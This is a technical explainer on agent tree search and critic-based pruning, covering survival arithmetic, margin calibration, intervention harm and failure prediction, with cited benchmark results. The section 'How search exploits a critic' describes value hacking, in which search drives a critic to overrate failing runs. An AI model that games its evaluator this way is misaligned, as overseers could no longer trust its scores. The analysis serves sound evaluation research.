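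Agent Alpha gives each node the highest score found anywhere below it, and favours nodes with high scores or few visits. Because it doesn't add scores along a path, a small bias can't build up step by step, but the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Twenty rounds with five candidates each produce up to 100 scores. If the candidates were equally good and each score had an independent error of about 0.2, the best score would be about 0.5 too high. Once scores move up the tree, Agent Alpha also compares scores from different groups of candidates, each judged against different alternatives.

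On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Agent Alpha completed 77.3% of tasks with GPT-5.2. The next-best system in the comparison, which makes ten complete attempts and picks the best, reached 72.6%, and people complete about 72%. Agent Alpha did worse than that system on tasks that span several applications, completing 59.1% compared with 63.9%. These tasks are among the longest in the test, and Tang and colleagues list lost context and errors in restoring earlier states among the causes of failure.

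They also changed parts of the system while using GPT-5-mini.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 64.3% |
| Candidates scored separately | 58.0% |
| Average score passed up the tree, not the highest | 45.4% |

The second row is close to the test missing from the work on the value tree, because it keeps the same search and changes how the judge scores. Joint scoring did 6.3 points better than separate scoring. Chance could account for some of that gap, since with about 360 tasks the difference between two independent runs has a typical error of about 3.6 points. Because the comparison is between joint and separate scoring, it can't show whether change scores work better than absolute ones.

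The larger drop in the third row suggests that using the highest score works better than averaging when the agent needs only one successful path, because bad alternatives lower the average even when one alternative is good. The value tree averages its nodes once it has an answer, and nobody has tested whether it would do better with the highest score.

Tang and colleagues also found that grouping several clicks into one step helped on long tasks. A single click can look pointless to a judge even when the task requires it. Groups of five worked better than single actions, but groups of seven did worse than groups of five, probably because the agent took too many actions before seeing the result.

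Joint scoring takes more time and money because the agent has to carry out every alternative before the judge can compare the results. With GPT-5-mini, successful tasks took an average of 1,117 seconds, compared with 313 seconds for a system that chose among three complete attempts. The lighthouse agent would use three of its five calls on one decision if it compared three searches. Li and colleagues estimate that search fees make up more than 90% of the cost of a question, so those extra calls would account for most of the bill. An agent on a tight search budget may have to score one result at a time, even if its critic would judge better by comparing alternatives.

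## What does it cost when a critic drops the wrong branch?

Suppose only one branch of a search leads to the right answer, and the critic keeps it 95% of the time in each round of pruning. The probability that the branch remains after ten rounds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance of keeping the right branch in one round | Still alive after 10 rounds | Still alive after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
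| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

The critic would need to be right 99.5% of the time in each round to have a 95% chance of keeping the branch through all ten.

This arithmetic holds only if the critic's mistakes are independent, only one branch leads to the answer, and a dropped branch never returns. In real searches, the answer is often more likely to survive. If two separate branches lead to it, at least one survives ten rounds 84% of the time. An agent may also propose a dropped step again. For example, the lighthouse agent could drop the search for "Ida Venn architect born" and propose the same query two steps later. Mistakes also tend to cluster. A critic that always errs on 5% of problems and never on the rest is still right 95% of the time on average, but it loses only 5% of problems, however many rounds there are.

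### How often the best branch goes

*PAC-CF* measures pruning errors on the puzzle of finding the shortest round trip through 50 cities, where researchers can calculate the best next step. They solved 24 of these puzzles exactly, picked points along each best route, and had a 14-billion-parameter model score eight possible next cities at each point, averaging 16 scores per city. At 87 of the points, the best next city was not the nearest one, which could mislead a judge that favours short hops. The other 96 points were an ordinary sample.

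| Rule | Best city removed, trap points | Best city removed, ordinary points | Best city removed by random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top four of eight | 64.4% | 52.1% | 50% |
| Keep the top six of eight | 39.1% | 24.0% | 25% |

The last column shows that the critic did no better than chance on ordinary points and worse on the traps. The other two columns therefore describe pruning by a critic that can't do the task, and a developer shouldn't take 64% as a typical error rate. Removing the best city also doesn't always do much harm, since a route through another city may be only slightly longer. Still, averaging 16 scores didn't reveal the problem, because repetition doesn't remove a consistent bias.

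### Pruning with a margin

A rule such as "keep the top four" ignores how close the scores are. In Game24, a player has to combine four numbers to make 24. Starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8, suppose the critic scores three possible first moves like this:

| First move | Numbers left | Score | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | Yes, as 4 × (7 − 1) |

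Keeping only the top two moves discards the third, which is the only one that works. *PAC-CF* addresses this by dropping a candidate only if it trails the leader by more than a set margin, so any margin of 6 or more would keep the third move.

The margin depends on how wrong the critic can be. If its average score for each candidate can be off by up to 10 points, two candidates whose true values are 20 points apart can end up with the same score, and extra calls will not separate them. The paper's mathematical analysis certifies a deletion only when the true gap is more than four times the possible bias, or 40 points here.

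Nobody knows that bias in advance, so the researchers estimate a margin from past tasks. They run the search on 60 tasks without the new rule, then a program checks the solutions and marks every candidate that led to a correct one. At each point in the search, they measure the gap between the leading candidate and the best marked one, and they keep the largest gap for each task. The margin is the 58th smallest of these 60 gaps.

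A new task's largest gap has at least a 58 in 61 chance (about 95%) of falling within the margin. If it does, at least one workable branch survives every round of pruning. Each calibration task contributes its worst round, so the guarantee covers a whole task and the 95% doesn't shrink with every round as it does in the table at the start.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same mix as the calibration tasks, the critic and search program stay the same, and the search reaches at least one point with a workable candidate. It also applies only to the path the search would have taken without the new rule. Once pruning changes that path, the candidates may differ from those in the calibration runs. In practice, the survival rate held up. With 100 requests per task, some workable branch survived every inspected round in 461 of 473 Game24 runs and 494 of 495 runs of a block-stacking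 task.

Keeping a branch doesn't mean the search will explore it, and the effect on results was mixed. The table shows averages across five search programs. The savings were measured on tasks that finished within the budget.

| Task | Change in score, 100 requests | Change in score, 500 requests | Tokens saved, 500 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | −1.0 | −1.8 | 13% |
| Block stacking | +3.0 | +1.2 | 6% |
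| Planning tool use | +1.2 | +1.2 | 13% |

One program, ToolTree, accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the average score at 500 requests fell by 0.9 points. On a 100-point scale, most margins were between 20 and 50 with the main critic and above 70 with the 14-billion-parameter model from the city puzzles. Shrinking the margins is risky. Lowering the target from 95% to 90% with that second critic cut one of its block-stacking margins from 90 points to 15, and the average loss on block stacking at 500 requests grew from 0.4 points to 7.8.

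### Search against picking a finished solution

A developer can avoid pruning by letting the model finish several solutions and choosing one at the end. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared this with several kinds of search on 23 sets of problems, using a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and the process reward model built for it.

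| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight solutions, the highest-scoring one chosen | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.8 to 71.9% |
| Eight solutions, majority vote | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the scorer sometimes failed to pick a correct solution even when scoring complete ones. The searches did no better, despite generating far more text. Greedy best-first search relies most on early scores because it always extends the highest-scoring partial solution and stops at the first one it finishes. Monte Carlo tree search instead completes a solution from each new point and uses only the scores of finished solutions.

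The scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was right near the end of a solution, and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues read this as a weakness of the scorer, though some of the difference is unavoidable. Early on, the outcome still depends on what the model writes next, so even a perfect estimate of value would predict it less well. The cause makes little difference for pruning, because early scores are less informative either way and acting on a wrong one does more harm.

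Judging unfinished work can still improve results. Self-Step Rejection and the Budget-Aware Value Tree both did so in 2026, though neither was compared with a judge choosing among finished attempts. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with a trained critic on 50 real software issues. The agent solved 22.8% of them in a single run. When the critic chose among four proposed actions at every step, a method called lookahead, the rate rose to 32.4%. When it chose among finished runs instead, the rate was 32.3% with five runs and 37.6% with ten. Combining lookahead with a choice among ten runs raised the rate to 44.1%, so the two methods can add to each other when the critic is good enough.

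### When an accurate alarm does harm

Dropping a step in a live run also disrupts the agent that wrote it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether a run would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. In one version of their system, when the critic predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and made it try again. In another, it only warned the agent. Each run allowed up to three interventions.

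On HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from several pages, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7 stayed at about 70%, and Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to 53%. Adjusting the critic's stated probabilities to match real failure rates barely helped MiniMax.

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without the critic, r the share of failures it rescues and d the share of successes it disrupts, then:

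change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The two effects balance when the agent's failure rate p equals d / (r + d), and the critic helps only when p is higher. The table gives this break-even rate for Qwen-3-8B on one run of 100 HotPotQA questions and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

| | HotPotQA | ALFWorld, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without the critic | 42 | 89 |
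| Rescued | 7 (17%) | 11 (12%) |
| Successes without the critic | 58 | 11 |
| Disrupted | 11 (19%) | 6 (56%) |
| Net change | −4 | +5 |
| Break-even failure rate | 53% | 82% |

The critic disrupted successful runs far more often on the household tasks, but it still helped there because few runs would have succeeded anyway. Those ALFWorld figures come from a 50-task pilot. In the full 202-task test, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

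Some apparent rescues and disruptions are due to luck. According to Vasudev and colleagues, always choosing the better of two ordinary runs would raise Qwen's score on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. A second run without a critic must therefore solve about 11 questions in 100 that the first missed, and miss about 11 that the first solved. Qwen's seven rescues and eleven disruptions do not exceed those numbers. MiniMax's 26-point loss is far too large for luck to explain.

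The break-even formula also needs rates from the task it is applied to. Qwen's success rate fell on both HotPotQA and a second set of questions under every version of the intervention, even though the paper's pooled counts for the two sets, 66 rescues and 31 disruptions, would imply a clear gain.

The disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues traced all began in the first two steps, in runs where the agent already had the right answer. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the answer immediately. The critic objected, so the agent began to search. That set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

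Predicting failure more accurately would not have helped much. Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by just 4 to 8 points. Always choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11 points.

### Hard task or bad run?

A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 may only be identifying hard tasks, not failing runs. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested for this using agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks.

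A typical AUROC mostly compares runs of different tasks (more than 99.9% of pairs in their data). A score based only on task difficulty reached 0.945, although it can't tell one run of a task from another. When they compared runs of the same task by the same model, critics reading the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55. In their simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once that same-task score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. Differences in task difficulty may also explain some of the accuracy that Vasudev and colleagues reported, since their 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks.

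Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found the same problem with seven recent models on 500 software issues. They could predict whether a model would fail an issue from how often other models failed it, with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors based on the run itself reached about 0.62, and they added nothing measurable once the researchers accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model's overall ability.

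The right response to a failure depends on its cause. If the issue is too hard for any available model, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one may succeed. Retrying makes sense only after a bad run, when the model failed on an issue it can solve. Bad runs are common. In a set of repeated runs by two older models, luck between runs accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. But an alarm that mostly responds to difficulty goes off on the issues where a retry is least likely to work. In an earlier system that Shi and Assunção cite, restarting the agent after an alarm added 0.2 percentage points.

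A difficulty estimate is still useful for deciding how to divide a budget among tasks. In the simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, allocating tokens according to difficulty worked better than stopping runs early. But the estimate can't help prune a search tree, because difficulty is the same for every branch.

### How search exploits a critic

A critic that is accurate on ordinary runs can become less accurate once a search relies on it. As with Agent Alpha, the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, and the excess grows with the number of proposals. If every action has a true 0.30 chance of success and the critic's typical error is 0.10, the highest of four scores averages about 0.40 and the highest of 32 about 0.51.

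In experiments by Zainullina and colleagues, the critic gave failing runs higher average values when the agent used lookahead than when it did not, an effect they call value hacking. The critic still gave successful runs higher values than failing ones, and the gap widened as runs went on. The success rate also rose, but it stopped improving at about eight proposals per step.

Two of the same researchers discuss the problem in *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, a 2025 post from Nebius, the cloud company where they built the system. They describe how the critic's values for failing runs grow as the agent works. One plausible reason is that chosen actions stay in the transcript, so whatever misled the critic at one step is still there at the next. They also warn that choosing among more finished runs can lower quality. In the paper, the success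 rate kept rising over the whole range tested, so the point at which more runs start to hurt probably depends on the critic.

A developer can retrain the critic on the runs that the search produces, so that it learns from the steps it misjudged. But the next search will look for new mistakes, and each round of searching and retraining is expensive. Nebius tried a critic that reasons in writing before it approves or rejects a finished run. With prompting alone, it approved too many bad runs. Nebius then trained critics with a penalty for wrongly approving a run, and one of them was the best it tested at picking successful runs. These critics were used only on finished runs, so nobody knows how well one would work if a search used it at every step.

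### Pruning more safely

All of this evidence favours pruning late. Early scores predict the outcome less well, and early interventions did most of the damage in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. On HotPotQA, Qwen scored 53% when interventions were allowed only after the fifth step. That was close to the 54% it scored with the critic at its best setting, though both were below the 57% it scored alone. Dropping a branch at 80% of its length saves only a fifth of its computation, but dropping branches early is no better than starting fewer if the critic can't tell them apart.

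When a developer has to cut early, near-duplicates are the safest branches to drop. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, describe a program that measures how similar the candidate steps at each point are. If the steps are nearly the same, it keeps the highest-scoring few and gives each fewer continuations. If they differ, it keeps them all. With Qwen3-32B on a standard set of mathematics problems, and a process reward model scoring the steps, this cut beam search's token use from about 10,100 to 7,800, while accuracy went from 86.3% to 86.0%. But with a smaller Llama model, beam search lost up to two points of accuracy on some problem sets, perhaps because two steps can look alike and differ in one crucial sign.

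When the candidates do differ, choosing survivors by a margin based on past tasks is safer than keeping a fixed number, and storing the dropped branches is even safer. The lighthouse agent can store them easily because its branches are only text, but a coding agent often can't because its files and running programs are hard to restore. Lookahead avoids this problem by scoring proposed actions before the agent carries one out. Running several complete attempts in separate copies of the project also avoids it.

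An external check can catch errors that no critic could find in the transcript. In one case from the Nebius post, an agent changed a function correctly and passed the test it had written, but never discovered that a second function in another file needed the same change. The second function never appeared in the transcript, so the critic confidently approved the run, but the project's tests failed. The lighthouse agent has no test suite, but a program could at least reject a biography that never mentions the lighthouse.

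A developer should test the whole system with and without pruning before trusting a critic to drop branches. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, which is enough to detect a collapse like MiniMax's but not to measure small effects. If an agent succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks, the critic has only five or six successes to disrupt in each round of runs. The pilot should also run the system twice without the critic to show how many outcomes change by chance. Shi and Assunção recommend giving the versions with and without the critic the same number of attempts, because an extra attempt can raise the success rate even when the critic chose the wrong moment for it.
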